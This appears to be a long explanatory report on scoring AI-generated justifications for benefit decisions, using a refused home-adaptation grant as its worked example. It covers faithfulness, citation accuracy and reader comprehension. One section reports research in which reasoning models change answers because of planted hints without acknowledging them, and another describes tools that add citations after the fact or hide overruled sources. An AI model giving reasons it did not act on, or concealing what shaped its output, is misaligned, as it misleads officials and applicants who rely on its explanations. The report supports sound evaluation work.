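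Plain language was the hardest requirement. Only four of the individual explanations met the policy's eighth-grade reading level, and no participant met it in both texts. The researchers also judged that a reader who did not know machine learning would probably not understand 88% of all solutions. Typical problems were terms such as "confusion matrix" and eye images with highlighted areas that the text did not explain. Grading did not reduce these problems, but it did make participants less likely to ignore how people would use the device, presumably because they earned marks for covering its limitations and how to report harm.

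The two experiments used different students in different semesters, and only the second group was told who the readers were, so the grading may not account for the whole difference. The second list left out the responsible organisation, and participants did not name it more often than before, which supports grading as the cause. The researchers judged readability themselves and with a standard formula, and no nurse or patient tested the texts. A language model would probably include more of the required items than the students did. But the experiment shows that rewarding people for including items can increase the number of items without making the text much more useful to readers.

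### Questions the text can answer

An assessor can list questions and check whether the text answers them, instead of listing required contents. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who in 1983 described explaining as an attempt to produce understanding in someone by answering questions. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) notes that Achinstein deliberately left out any fixed taxonomy of questions, and that the questions need not be about causes. On this view, filling in a standard template is not really explaining, because nobody has considered what the reader wants to know, so many decision letters would not count as explanations.

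In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), Sovrano and Vitali turned the idea into a score called the degree of explainability. Unlike Achinstein, they use a predefined list of very general questions, such as "why?", "how?" and "what?", which they call archetypal.

To calculate the score, one first chooses the aspects that the text ought to explain, such as the income limit. Software breaks the text into details and rates how pertinent each detail is to each question about each aspect, from 0 to 1. For every pair of question and aspect, it adds up the ratings that reach a threshold *t*:

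P(q, a) = Σ p(d, q, a), over all details d with p(d, q, a) ≥ t

The average degree of explainability is the mean of these sums over all the questions Q and aspects A:

average DoX = Σ P(q, a) ÷ (|Q| × |A|)

Suppose three details in a justification have ratings of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 for the question "why does the income limit matter?", and the threshold is 0.3. The sum for that justification and question is 1.2, because the third detail is below the threshold and does not count.

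This makes it possible to compare texts on different subjects without writing a new checklist for each. But the ratings measure only pertinence, so a sentence that wrongly gives the limit as €82,000 is about as pertinent to "what is the limit?" as one that correctly gives it as €28,000. And because the ratings are added together, a longer text can score higher by containing more relevant details, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on concise explanations.

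A second measure, soundness, can deal with false statements. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza et al., 2013) separated soundness from completeness in a study of a music recommender. It defines an explanation as sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Among the 17 participants, completeness did more than soundness to help people understand the recommender, but participants lost trust in explanations that were very unsound. The study was small, covered only song recommendations, and predates the era of language models. Its distinction between soundness and completeness has lasted better than its finding that completeness helps understanding more.

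The soundness of a justification can be measured as the share of its statements that are true. Soundness and completeness are also used to score citations, where they are called precision and recall. The assessor still has to decide what the statements should accurately describe. For example, "The applicant's income exceeds the limit" may accurately describe the regulation and the file but have had no influence on the system's recommendation.

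### Whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation

A justification is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable the explanation appears, and from utility, which is whether it helps users achieve their goals. A readable and persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

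An agency needs a faithful explanation, one that describes what the system actually responds to, if it wants to predict the system's errors or find out whether it disadvantages some applicants. The GDPR also gives people a right to know the principles "actually applied", which an argument composed afterwards may not reflect. Faithfulness may not matter to an official checking whether a refusal is lawful, who can assess the argument on its merits, just as a court can uphold a decision without knowing what prompted it.

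Most research on faithfulness in language models is about the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A justification may instead be a separate text that the system writes after it has a recommendation. Findings about chains of thought do not transfer directly to such a text, though there is little reason to expect it to be more faithful.

The commonest test plants a hint. The experimenter records the model's answer to a question and then asks again with something added. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the addition is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks a different option, chosen at random, is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answers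 correctly and hints at wrong answers, so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not affect the result. Its questions are also open-ended, which makes it unlikely that the model will arrive at the hinted answer by guessing. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

An agency could adapt this to grants by taking 200 files in which the system rightly recommends approval and adding an unsigned note to each saying that a colleague would refuse. If 40 recommendations changed to refusal and 10 of the new justifications mentioned the note, the acknowledgement rate would be 25%. A second system that changed only four recommendations and mentioned the note in one justification would also score 25%, although the note changed its recommendations a tenth as often. The agency therefore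 needs to measure both how often the note changes a recommendation and how often the new justification mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported results of such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, but the problem persists. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a representative failure in which the answer changes to match a misleading hint while the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The paper treats this as a shortcut in which some of the information in the prompt goes directly to the answer, rather than through the chain of thought as it would in faithful reasoning.

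The percentages also depend on how researchers decide whether a hint was acknowledged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared several classifiers, including one that searched for set phrases and one that used a language model, Claude Sonnet, as a judge. In one example, the reasoning mentioned that a professor had suggested B, then analysed some chemical properties and arrived at B "also". The phrase search counted this as faithful because the text mentioned the hint, but the judge counted it as unfaithful because the text did not present the hint as a reason for the answer.

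Overall faithfulness rates varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the classifier. The gap was 2.9 points for one type of hint and 43.4 points for hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion. A supplier could raise a system's measured faithfulness by several points just by changing the classifier.

Researchers also disagree about what a failed test means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a model, so it may leave out an influence without misdescribing the rest. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the hint test detects incompleteness, and researchers may be too quick to treat the result as unsoundness. This argument is fair when the omitted influence is one of many, but less convincing when that influence reversed the answer, as it apparently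 does in every case that counts towards the score.

Planted hints also don't cover everything that could go wrong. In its review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness about hints from faithfulness of reasoning in general, and cites work that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too. It also describes a different kind of test, in which researchers make a model unlearn one of its stated reasoning steps and check whether its prediction changes.

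Tests of the two kinds agree only in part. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to do better on one family of measures and checked whether they also improved on the other. "Contextual" measures change the text the model works from, for example by cutting its reasoning short, while "parametric" measures change what the model has stored. Training on contextual measures improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and dataset. Training on parametric measures improved contextual faithfulness in 24 of 30 combinations on one dataset and 23 of 25 on another. The gains from contextual training varied widely in size, so a good result on one measure is some evidence of a good result on another, but the other still needs to be tested. Seth and Sankarapu also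 warn that explanations optimised for a particular metric may perform well on it without reflecting how the model decides.

*Position* (2026) describes the most practical test for an agency, which is to change the factors presented as decisive in a chain of thought and see whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies. For the refused grant, the tester would lower the household's income in the prompt from €31,000 to €27,000 and run the system again. If it still recommends refusal, income was not decisive in the way the justification implied. If it now recommends approval, income did matter, but other things may have mattered too, so the tester should also change details that are not in the justification, such as the applicant's postcode. The same runs would show whether the agency can truthfully tell the applicant how different data would have changed the recommendation, as the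 Court suggested in C-203/22.

### Scoring the refused grant

The justification for refusing the home-adaptation grant states three things: the household's income, the rule for assessing it and the income limit. The table shows how the justification scores against several of the lists above. The six questions are invented: which income figure counted, where it came from, what the limit is, which rule sets it, whether an exception could apply, and how to object.

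| Standard | Items present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| French duty to state law and fact | 2 of 2 | nothing |
| French items on algorithmic decisions | 3 of 4 | how far the system contributed |
| An applicant's six questions | 4 of 6 | exceptions; how to object |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | 1 of 2 | the role of the AI system |
| ICO's six types of explanation | 2 of 6 | responsibility; fairness; safety and performance; impact |

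The scores for the same three sentences range from 33% to 100%. Soundness is perfect because all three statements are true of the file and the regulation. The score of three out of four on the French list is generous because it assumes the system only compared the income with the limit.

Only the applicant's questions expose the omission of Article 9, the hardship exception that makes the refusal wrong, because one of them is about exceptions. A supplier could satisfy the French list, Article 86 and the ICO's six types by adding a page about the AI system, and the text would still not mention hardship. Under *South Bucks v Porter*, the reasons are inadequate if hardship was one of the main issues, which it probably was if the applicant described hers in the application. If she left it out because she did not know it mattered, the reasons may well be adequate in law.

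The degree of explainability is just as sensitive to the choice of aspects. Suppose the text scores 0.6 on average for assessed income and 0.6 for the income limit. Its score is 0.6 if those are the only two aspects, but it falls to 0.4 if the assessor adds the hardship exception, which the text does not cover.

Someone has to know that Article 9 exists to include it on the list. In a complicated case, they may have to solve the legal problem before scoring the answer, so using a score saves much less work. The work is manageable for a single grant regulation, because a lawyer can list the exceptions to the income limit once and the agency can require every refusal on income grounds to state why none of them applies. The system could still get that wrong, but it would have to make a claim about Article 9 that the official could check.

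Readers cannot score faithfulness from the text. The system may have only compared two numbers and never retrieved Article 9, in which case the justification accurately describes how it reached a wrong recommendation. Or the system may have considered the exception and rejected it because of a remark in the file that the applicant was "difficult". The justification would read the same in both cases, and only a rerun without the remark would show the difference.

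## How citations of sources and regulations are scored

An assessor can score the citations in a justification without first deciding what the text should contain. The text includes both the statements and their sources, so the assessor only has to open each source and compare it with the statement that cites it. This takes less legal knowledge than drawing up a checklist, but it cannot detect omissions.

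### From sentences to percentages

The usual procedure comes from an audit of search engines that answer questions in prose and attach citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four such engines and relied on 34 annotators to assess the answers. Applied to a justification, their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into statements. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement.
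2. Set aside statements that need no support. They keep every statement about the outside world, however obvious, and drop only questions to the user and remarks by the system about itself.
3. Match each statement to the citations in the same sentence.
4. Open each source and judge whether it supports all of the statement, part of it or none of it.
5. Where a statement has several citations, judge whether the sources together support all of it.

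Two formulas turn these judgements into scores:

Citation recall = (statements needing support that their citations fully support) ÷ (all statements needing support)

Citation precision = (citations that support their statement) ÷ (all citations)

A citation that fully supports its statement counts towards precision. One that supports only part of the statement counts if the citations together support all of it and no single citation does. Without this rule, a text would score lower for combining two sources. Liu and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is high only if both are high.

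Recall and precision are both needed because a text can inflate either one at the expense of the other. Citing every page on the internet after each sentence would give high recall but very low precision. A ten-sentence text with one well-chosen citation would have 100% precision but only 10% recall.

On average, the engines' citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures describe products from early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

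When recall is scored by sentence, the result can depend heavily on how the writer divides claims between sentences. If a justification gives three figures and one is wrong, recall is 67% when each figure has its own sentence, but zero when all three share one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may contain several claims and leave a finer division to later work. The assessor also has to decide whether a conclusion such as "the application is therefore refused" needs a citation, since it follows from the other statements and no source states it. An agency that compares suppliers should settle both points before it starts counting.

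### The refused grant

The justification for refusing the home-adaptation grant has three statements, each with one citation. The sources clearly support the statements about the household's income and the limit. The remaining statement, that €31,000 is the assessed income, cites Article 5. An assessor who reads this statement together with the sentence about the tax statement will accept it as supported, so recall and precision are both 100%.

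A stricter assessor who opens only Article 5 will find the rule for assessing income but no figure for this household. The citation then supports only part of the statement, and recall and precision both drop to 67%. The supplier can fix this by citing the tax statement again alongside Article 5. Together, the two sources support the whole statement, which brings recall back to three out of three and precision to four out of four. The omission of the hardship exception in Article 9 affects neither score.

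A third score is needed to detect that omission:

Provision coverage = (provisions governing the case that the justification cites) ÷ (all provisions governing the case)

Articles 4, 5 and 9 govern the case, and the justification cites two of them but omits the decisive one, so coverage is 67%. Citing Articles 4 and 9 without Article 5 would have given the same score, but would have shown the official the decisive provision, so it is worth reporting which provisions are missing as well as how many.

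The assessor can count the denominators for recall and precision in the text, but a legal expert has to determine the denominator for coverage, because it depends on how the law applies to the facts. Even experts may disagree, for example about whether Article 9 governs every refusal on income grounds or only those where something in the file points to hardship. If the list also had to include the articles on definitions and appeals, coverage would fall to two out of five, or 40%.

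The alternative is to have an expert write a reference answer in advance. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research tools, used this method. Law firms contributed 200 questions about US law, each with an ideal response and the sources they expected to see. The lawyers and law librarians who scored the tools could compare each response with the reference instead of researching the question themselves, and could use their discretion where a reference answer seemed incomplete.

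Scoring against reference answers has limits. Vals AI acknowledges that some questions have a single correct source while others have an almost limitless number. It also suspects that practising lawyers, who answered the same questions for comparison, lost points because their shorter responses left out elements of the reference answer.

Coverage is also easy to inflate. If a justification cites "the grant regulation" after every statement about the law, all three scores can reach 100% because the regulation contains Articles 4, 5 and 9, but the official then has to search the whole document. Requiring citations to individual articles prevents this, but a system could still list every article it has. A sentence such as "Articles 4, 5 and 9 apply to this application" tells the official where to look and earns full coverage, but doesn't state whether the applicant qualifies for the exception.

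### Automated judges

Opening every source takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the annotator with a natural language inference model, a program that judges whether one text entails another. Write φ(source, statement) = 1 if the model finds that the source entails the statement, and 0 if not. The rules are then:

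- A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for all its sources taken together. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation is irrelevant if φ = 0 for that source alone and φ = 1 for the statement's other sources taken together.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

The scores for the whole text are averages over its statements and its citations. In the repaired version of the grant refusal, the statement about assessed income cites both Article 5 and the tax statement. Both citations count because the two sources support the statement only together. If the system also cited Article 2 on definitions for this statement, that citation would be irrelevant, because Article 2 does not support the statement alone and the other two sources support it without Article 2. Precision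 would fall from four out of four to four out of five.

Gao and colleagues compared the automated verdicts with human ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The program matched the human verdicts on 85.1% of statements and 77.6% of citations. It could not recognise partial support, which made its precision scores lower than the human ones.

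The program and the annotators agreed much more closely on averages than on individual verdicts. On one set of questions, annotators gave ChatGPT's answers a recall of 74.7% and the program gave them 75.3%. Errors in both directions largely cancel out over hundreds of statements, but not in a single file. An agency can use an automated judge of this quality to help compare two systems, but should not use it to decide which justifications officials can leave unchecked.

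Automated scores also become less reliable once a developer optimises for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automated recall. On one set of questions, the automated score rose by 8.6 points but the annotators' score rose by only 4.6, so almost half of the automated gain did not appear in the annotators' score. On another set, the automated score rose by 10.2 points and the annotators' score by 8.9.

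Current language models are probably better judges of plain entailment than the program from 2023, but legal support involves more than entailment, and researchers who score legal tools still tend to use people. Vals AI had at least two evaluators score every response blind. In an earlier study of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) also scored responses by hand and considered it unsuitable to let such tools check themselves. To test their consistency, they asked another assessor, who had only the written criteria, to rescore 48 responses. The new verdicts matched the originals in 85.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. People working from detailed criteria therefore still disagree about roughly one response in seven, and a gap of two or three points between suppliers may not reflect a real difference.

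### Five faults

The best-known fault is an invented source. In the grant case, the AI might cite Article 40 of a regulation that has only twelve articles. Magesh and colleagues report that a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw described a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Anyone who looks for the source will discover the problem, but some readers won't look. According to Vals AI, there are more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which practitioners used AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis.

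Magesh and colleagues consider a real source that does not support the statement potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice the problem. When they asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case. But no such judge ever served, and someone else had written the opinion. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A buyer who reads such a claim should ask which errors it rules out.

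A regulation may fully support a statement but no longer be in force. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri provision that made it an offence to camp on state land, and cited the judgment in which the state's supreme court had struck that provision down. Suppose the city had raised its income limit to €33,000 in January, but the justification still cited the old version of Article 4. An assessor who opened that version would find €28,000 and pass the citation. Liu and colleagues do not check whether a source is still in force, but Magesh and colleagues do, because they count a response as grounded only if it refers to law that governs the question.

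Some systems may hide their reliance on overruled cases while trying to avoid citing them. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that the publisher had flagged as bad law. Leaving out the citation would lower recall but not precision. The reader would also lose the link that could have revealed the problem.

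Neither recall nor precision can detect the omission of Article 9, which can easily result from the way these systems find sources. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program selects documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The search typically favours passages that resemble the query. A query about income and grants will find Articles 4 and 5, but it may miss an exception for "exceptional personal circumstances" if the exception doesn't mention income. Even if the search finds the exception, the model may follow the general rule because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, its training data may contain far more text about that rule.

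In all of these cases, an expert can find the fault by reading the justification and the law, but this reading can't show whether a source that supports the statement played any part in producing it.

### Sources the system did not use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The source must be among the documents the system retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. A system can meet the first two conditions but not the third if it answers from what the model learned in training and then looks for a document that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a document containing that fact, and the citation looks the same as it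 would if the model had taken the answer from the document.

To find out how often this happens, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The model used passages from Wikipedia to answer questions that people had typed into a search engine. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. A document should not be cited merely because it contains the phrase, so if the model cites the altered document, it is probably just matching words.

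The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure is the rate at which the model cited altered documents in the condition where it did so most often, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. Documents that the model already treated as relevant may also have partly supported the phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that their method assumes the extra text does not change how the model produces its answer. The experiment shows that a model can choose citations by matching words, but it does not measure how often current systems do so.

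An agency can test its own system for this by editing the copy of Article 4 that the system reads, changing the limit from €28,000 to €35,000, and running the case again. If the justification now gives €35,000, the system is reading the article. If it still gives €28,000 and cites Article 4, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps from the model's training. In that case the citation is correct today, but after the limit is next amended, the system may still report the old limit while citing the new text.

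Buyers can also ask when the system chooses its sources. If it writes the answer first and looks for sources afterwards, its citations cannot be faithful, because the sources had no influence on the answer. The citations may also be incorrect. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then matched each statement to the most similar passage. These answers scored 38.3% for correctness, close to the 40.4% ChatGPT scored when given passages, but their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

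The table shows how each fault affects the three scores.

| Fault | Citation recall | Citation precision | Provision coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | falls, unless another source supports the statement | falls | falls only if a governing provision is missing as a result |
| Real source that does not support the statement | falls, unless another source supports the statement | falls | falls only if a governing provision is missing as a result |
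| Superseded regulation | falls only if the assessor checks what is in force | falls only if the assessor checks what is in force | falls only if the list specifies the current version |
| Omitted provision | unchanged | unchanged | falls |
| Supporting source that played no part | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Only an experiment such as the altered limit can reveal the fault in the last row.

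### How often legal research tools get it wrong

Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. They registered the questions before testing to avoid suspicion that they had picked ones that produced errors. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no citation for a key proposition. Only responses that were both correct and properly cited counted as accurate.

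Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, largely because it could only search articles by the publisher's own lawyers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Access to a legal database therefore seems to reduce hallucinations, but it falls far short of eliminating them.

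These rates are for whole responses, so subtracting them from 100% does not give citation recall. One false statement is enough to fail a response, so longer responses fail more often. Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. Suppose that both tools got 2% of their statements wrong, that errors were independent, and that Westlaw made 16 statements per response and Lexis+ AI 10, roughly in proportion to their lengths. Then 28% of Westlaw's responses and 18% of Lexis+ AI's would contain an error. The real gap was larger, but length could account for much of it. Magesh and colleagues also note that longer responses take more time to verify, so an official would spend longer checking them whether or not they contained errors.

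The questions were deliberately varied and often hard. Some had false premises, and over a third concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Routine benefit cases may be easier. The versions of the tools tested are also out of date, since the researchers tested them between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version shortly afterwards. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for this reason.

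Vals AI collected responses in July 2025 from ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It scored each response on accuracy, on the relevance and validity of the sources cited, and on how suitable it was to share with a client. The specialised tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but six points higher for their sources. Equally accurate answers can therefore come with citations of different quality. The clearest example was a question about the law in all 50 states, which ChatGPT and the practising lawyers in the comparison group answered correctly and completely while citing only a handful of public sources. The lawyers scored 69% overall, below the four AI products, which scored 74% to 78%.

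The two studies cannot show that error rates have fallen since 2024, because they tested different products with different questions. They also scored responses differently. Vals AI gave partial credit, whereas Magesh and colleagues failed a response for a single error. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders are missing from Vals AI's comparison. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. Vals AI's results may therefore be better than those of the market as a whole.

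### Tests on public policy

Newer benchmarks are closer to the work of public bodies than tests of legal research tools, which serve lawyers. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on about 21,000 questions about US and Chinese public policy. The models had to recall details, such as a policy's date or the content of an article, in some questions and apply a policy to a situation in others. On recall, they scored 46–59% for US policy and 42–62% for Chinese policy. They scored higher on application, at 66–77% for US policy and 69–80% for Chinese policy.

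The gap between recall and application scores is partly due to the question format. The recall questions were all multiple-choice or true-or-false, while the application questions included open ones, for which other language models awarded partial marks. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, they were poor at recalling article numbers and dates, which make up a citation, although the right answer was among the options. This is a good reason to give a system the text of the regulation instead of relying on the model's recall. The benchmark does not score citations, so it cannot show how much that would help.

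In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft recommendations from the findings of reviews of care homes, foster care and child protection. The recommendations were for improving services, not for deciding individual cases. Subject experts compared 240 of them with the evidence and with the human reviewers' recommendations. One criterion was whether a recommendation was meaningful in light of the evidence. This is a looser test than whether a source supports a statement, because a sensible proposal may go well beyond the review's findings.

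An agency will probably have to build a test from its own files to measure its system's provision coverage. Decisions overturned on appeal are a good place to start, because the appeal body often names the provision that the first official missed, which gives the agency part of the reference answer. But these cases are not a representative sample, because they include only people who appealed, and an applicant who never learned of Article 9 is less likely to have done so.

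## How comprehension by non-experts is measured

An assessor can score a justification's citations without involving the applicant, but comprehension depends on the reader as well as the text. A welfare lawyer may easily follow a letter that the applicant doesn't understand. Besides the 1-to-5 rating that Yang and colleagues propose, measures range from formulas that need no reader to tests in which the reader has to notice an omission. A bad justification can score well on most of these measures.

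### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how difficult a text is from the length of its words and sentences. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Kincaid and colleagues published in 1975 for the US Navy. It gives the result as a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Your income is above the limit, so we cannot give you a grant" has 13 words and 17 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 4.9, so a child of about ten should be able to read it. If "above" becomes "below", the sentence no longer makes sense but still scores 4.9. The formula does not account for meaning, truth, sentence order or whether readers know the words. Adding the jargon term "means test" would improve the score of most official letters, because both words are short.

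If the letter also said "The limit may not apply to applicants in hardship," its grade would rise to 5.3. By this measure, the letter is easier to read without the one fact the applicant needs.

A formula is still a quick way to find sentences that are far too long. A target such as the eighth-grade level in Nahar and colleagues' experiment can rule out some unreadable texts, but meeting it doesn't show that anyone will understand the letter. The numbers in the formula are also specific to English. German writes "income limit" as one word, *Einkommensgrenze*. Its five syllables would raise the grade, even though German readers find the word no harder than English readers find "income limit".

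### Asking readers whether it was clear

The simplest way to involve readers is to ask them whether they understood. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) did this with a program that explains a hospital's nursing rota. When a user asks why a nurse did not get a certain shift, the program forces that shift into the rota, solves the problem again and reports which rules or preferences the new rota breaks.

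Researchers showed two explanations to 12 people, about whom their paper gives no details, and asked "Does this explanation make sense?" Nine of the 12 answered yes for each explanation, and most of the others said yes after rereading it. The participants also rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Eleven gave the first a 4 or 5, and ten gave the second a 4 or 5. No question tested whether they had understood correctly. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, nine yes answers would be compatible with a true share of people answering yes anywhere between about 47% and 91%.

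The second explanation shows how much this kind of question can miss. Its main claim is that if a nurse called Howard had worked the day shift on 8 February, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The program had not established this, because it had stopped searching after five seconds without a definite answer and used the latest rota it had found. A note adds that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that some schedule might violate none. None of the 12 said that the explanation made no sense, and they could not tell from the text that its main claim was unproven.

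Clarity ratings capture something useful, because an applicant who can't understand a letter may give up. But a fluent text can get a high rating with very little content. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite a well-known 1978 experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, "Because I have to make copies" worked nearly as well as a real reason.

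### Questions about the text and inferences from it

In a comprehension test, readers answer questions about what the justification contains, such as the income limit or the legal article that sets it, and the score is the share of correct answers. Readers can answer with the text in front of them or from memory. Since applicants can keep the letter, testing with the text available is the fairer way to measure whether the letter works for them.

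Some correct answers are guesses or come from what people already knew. Researchers can estimate how many by asking the same questions of a control group that hasn't seen the letter. If the control group scores 60% and the readers score 75%, the letter added 15 percentage points.

Test writers usually base their questions on the text, so errors in the text carry over to the test. If a letter wrongly gives the limit as €82,000, a reader who answers "€82,000" is marked correct.

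Inference questions are harder because readers have to combine several statements to reach an answer that is not stated in the text. They can expose someone who is only copying phrases, but a reader who reasons correctly from an incomplete text can still reach a false conclusion. For example, a question might ask whether anyone with an assessed income of €31,000 can get this grant. The answer based on the refusal letter alone is no, but Article 9 of the regulation allows it in cases of hardship. With an answer key based on the letter, the wrong answer would be marked correct and readers who know about Article 9 would lose marks. Someone who knows the regulation, and preferably does not work for the supplier, should therefore write the key.

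### Predicting the system's next recommendation

Researchers also describe a new case and ask people what the system will do with it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) included such tasks in an experiment with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four explanations of models that estimated whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, and judged statements about each.

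One explanation was a chart showing how the prediction for a person would change with two measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. Participants judged 85% of the statements about the charts correctly. A typical statement was that raising this person's glucose to a certain level would change the prediction from low to high risk. When the explanation was the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation with a table of coefficients, participants judged only 50% correctly. The full model was the most complete explanation, since it contains everything needed to work out any prediction, but participants understood it least.

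Of these measures, only asking people to predict the system's decisions can show whether a justification is unfaithful. Suppose the system refused the home-adaptation grant because a remark in the file called the applicant "difficult", but the letter gave her high income as the reason. People who believed the letter would predict approval for a similar applicant with a low income, and they would be wrong whenever that applicant's file contained such a remark. The test can reveal this only if it includes such cases, so the tester has to suspect the problem in advance.

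A correct prediction shows that someone understands the system, but not necessarily the law. Suppose the next applicant also has an income of €31,000 and clearly qualifies for the hardship exception. The system again fails to apply Article 9 and recommends refusal. Someone who knows only the letter predicts this correctly, while a welfare adviser who knows the exception and assumes the system applies it predicts approval and is marked wrong. Readers who score well on this test may therefore have learned only the system's mistake.

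The mix of test cases also affects scores. If the system recommends refusal in nine out of ten cases, someone who always answers "refuse" scores 90% without reading anything. An even mix of refusals and approvals avoids this.

### Noticing what is missing

Xuan and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what an explanation left out. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to assess and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One explanation was a bar chart showing how important each measurement was to the model overall, and the statement was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart shows how much each measurement matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk.

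Participants found it much harder to recognise when an explanation did not settle whether a statement was true. They did best with counterfactuals, which give the smallest change that would alter a prediction, but even then only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Participants who were good at judging what the explanations contained were not clearly better at recognising what they left out. A high score on questions about an explanation's content is therefore weak evidence that a reader will notice an omission.

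For the bar charts and the full models, participants who got the question about missing information wrong were more confident in their answers than those who got it right.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The evidence for this is weaker, since they compared only four types of explanation and each came with its own statements, some of which may just have been harder.

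In the grant case, a tester could use the same method with the statement "No exception to the income limit applies to you." But the applicant would learn from this statement that there may be exceptions, which the letter did not mention. A more demanding test is to ask what she would check before accepting the decision and see whether she mentions exceptions unprompted. The tester should ask this open question first, so that the applicant doesn't get the idea from another item.

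The table shows how an imaginary applicant might do. She reads the letter carefully and has never heard of Article 9.

| Measure | Question | Her answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated clarity | How well do you understand this letter, from 1 to 5? | 5 | top rating |
| Question about the text | What is the income limit? | €28,000 | correct |
| Inference | How far above the limit is your assessed income? | €3,000 | correct |
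| Prediction | Your neighbour makes the same application with an assessed income of €27,000. What will the system recommend? | approval | correct |
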